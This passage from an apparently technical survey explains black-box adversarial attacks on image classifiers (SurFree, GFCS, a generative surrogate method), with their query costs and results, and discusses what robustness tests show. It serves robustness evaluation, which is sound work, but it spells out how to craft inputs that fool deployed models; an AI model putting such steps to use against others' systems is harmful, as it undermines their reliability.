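| SurFree (2020) | Target's labels | 500 to 2,000 |
| GFCS (2022) | Target's class scores, proxy's weights | 4 to 18 (median) |

ZOO estimates the target's gradient numerically and follows the estimate, which takes many queries for large images. Later attacks need fewer because they limit the search, for example to smooth patterns.

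*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) estimates no gradient. The attack starts with a heavily altered image that the target misclassifies and moves it closer to the original. Suppose the current image is at a distance of 10 from the original. SurFree picks a random direction at right angles to the line between the two images, turns the line towards it by an angle θ, and tests the point on the turned line at distance 10·cos θ from the original. With θ = 30°, that distance is 8.7. If the target still misclassifies the point, SurFree uses a few more queries to refine the angle. If not, it tries the opposite turn, then smaller angles, and finally a new direction. If the decision boundary is flat, turning by θ gives a point at distance 10·cos θ the best chance of being misclassified.

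On 350 ImageNet photographs, SurFree came within a distance of 10 of the original for 44% of images after 500 queries and 73% after 2,000. A distance of 10 is a typical change of about 7 per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255. HopSkipJump, which uses many of its queries to estimate gradients, reached 13% and 40%. After 10,000 queries, however, QEBA, which also estimates gradients, had a smaller average distance than SurFree (2.1 against 2.7). Estimating gradients is therefore worth the queries it uses only when the attacker can make many of them.

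Hybrid attacks use a surrogate's gradient to choose which queries to send to the target. This saves many queries because the surrogate supplies most of the direction and the target's answers correct it. In the four-weight example, following the surrogate's signs lowers the score by 0.45, and one more query, with the third change reversed, would show that a reduction of 0.65 is possible.

*Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) presents a hybrid attack called GFCS. It takes a step along the proxy's gradient and keeps the step if the target's margin shrinks. Otherwise, it tries the opposite step. If both fail, it tries random combinations of the proxy's class-score gradients until one works, then returns to the ordinary gradient. With ResNet-152 as the proxy, GFCS needed a median of 6 queries against VGG-16, 4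 against ResNet-50 and 18 against Inception-v3. It succeeded on at least 98.6% of images against each target, with a typical change of at most about 8 per colour value.

The gradient of a single proxy was enough to succeed on 59%, 76% and 38% of images for the three targets. With four proxies to choose from, the gradients alone succeeded on 99%, 97% and 80%. The attack needed the random combinations only for the remaining images.

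All three targets were undefended networks with the same task and training images as the proxies. The results for BASES and TREMBA show that hybrid attacks can become much less effective when the target is robust and the proxies are not. Against those robust targets, the strongest black-box attack was Square, which uses no proxies.

### Generative surrogates

A student trained on few queries may misplace the boundaries between classes, so an attack that crosses the student's boundary may not cross the target's. In *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) therefore train a network that generates images near the boundaries instead of one that only predicts labels.

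1. Train a generator to turn random numbers z and a class y into a realistic image G(z, y), with a second network that judges whether images look real.
2. Query the target with the generated images and train a student to reproduce its answers.
3. Use the student to push the generated images towards its class boundaries, and reward variety so that they cover the boundaries between all pairs of classes.
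4. To attack an image x, search for the z that brings G(z, y) closest to x, for every class y except the correct one.
5. Take the closest result. The attack fails if even that image differs from x by more than the limit.

The attack queries the target only during training, so attacking more images requires no further queries. Each image takes more computation than a single gradient step would, because a data set with 100 classes requires 99 searches per image. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Moraffah and Liu report higher success rates than for attacks that use ordinary student models. But their generator learns the decision boundaries from a student, so it can reproduce that student's mistakes.

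### Cost per example and strength in one step

In their 2020 survey, Liu and colleagues described surrogate attacks as needing a lot of computation for each example but potentially stronger than white-box attacks when the attacker takes a single step. The claim about computation is true only of local surrogates. Fitting one can take about 1,000 queries for each input, compared with ten passes of backpropagation for PGD. A global surrogate needs far fewer queries per example because the attacker can reuse it. The student that Papernot and colleagues trained on hand-drawn digits needed 6,400 labelled images, or about six queries per example if the attacker makes 1,000 examples, and a proxy needs no queries.

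An attack that uses a surrogate's gradient is stronger than one that uses the target's own gradient only in special cases. For a very small step, no direction beats the target's true gradient, by definition. A surrogate can do better if the target has a fine ripple that gives its gradient the wrong sign, or if a defence masks the gradient. A white-box attacker can often get the same benefit by averaging the target's gradient over noisy copies of the input.

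Wang and colleagues found that a single step computed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50 itself (54.6% against 49.2%). This seems to support the claim, but VGG-16 may simply be easier to fool. A fair test would attack the same target twice, once with its own gradient and once with a surrogate's. A white-box attacker can also take more than one step, and ten steps succeeded on 99.6% of images.

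### What surviving an attack shows

Withstanding examples from an ordinary proxy is very weak evidence that a model is robust. LGV changed 1% of the robust Swin-L's answers, while AutoAttack changed 26%. Withstanding a query-only attack is better evidence, because masked gradients don't hinder a search that uses no gradients, but it only rules out errors the search could find within its query budget. Square, a query-only attack, found about a third as many errors in Swin-L as AutoAttack did.

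Surviving PGD is stronger evidence that a model is robust if its gradient is reliable. To check the gradient, the developer can look for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed and also run PGD with no limit on the size of the change. An attack that can replace the whole image should always succeed, so if it fails, the attack isn't working properly. The developer can then use AutoAttack or a proxy-guided attack to look for gradient masking that these checks miss.

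A model that withstands all of these attacks may still have adversarial examples that they missed. Djilani and colleagues note that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robustness, which is generally too hard to compute exactly.

A defence can also score well against white-box attacks and still be vulnerable to transfer attacks. One that combined a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second on RobustBench, yet several proxy-based attacks fooled it more often than older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary proxies. A developer who keeps the weights private should therefore also run transfer attacks, using proxies that resemble each component.

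An outside auditor can run only the black-box tests. A successful attack proves that the target is vulnerable, because the target itself gave the wrong answer, but a failed attack may only mean that the surrogate matched the target poorly or that the query budget was too small.
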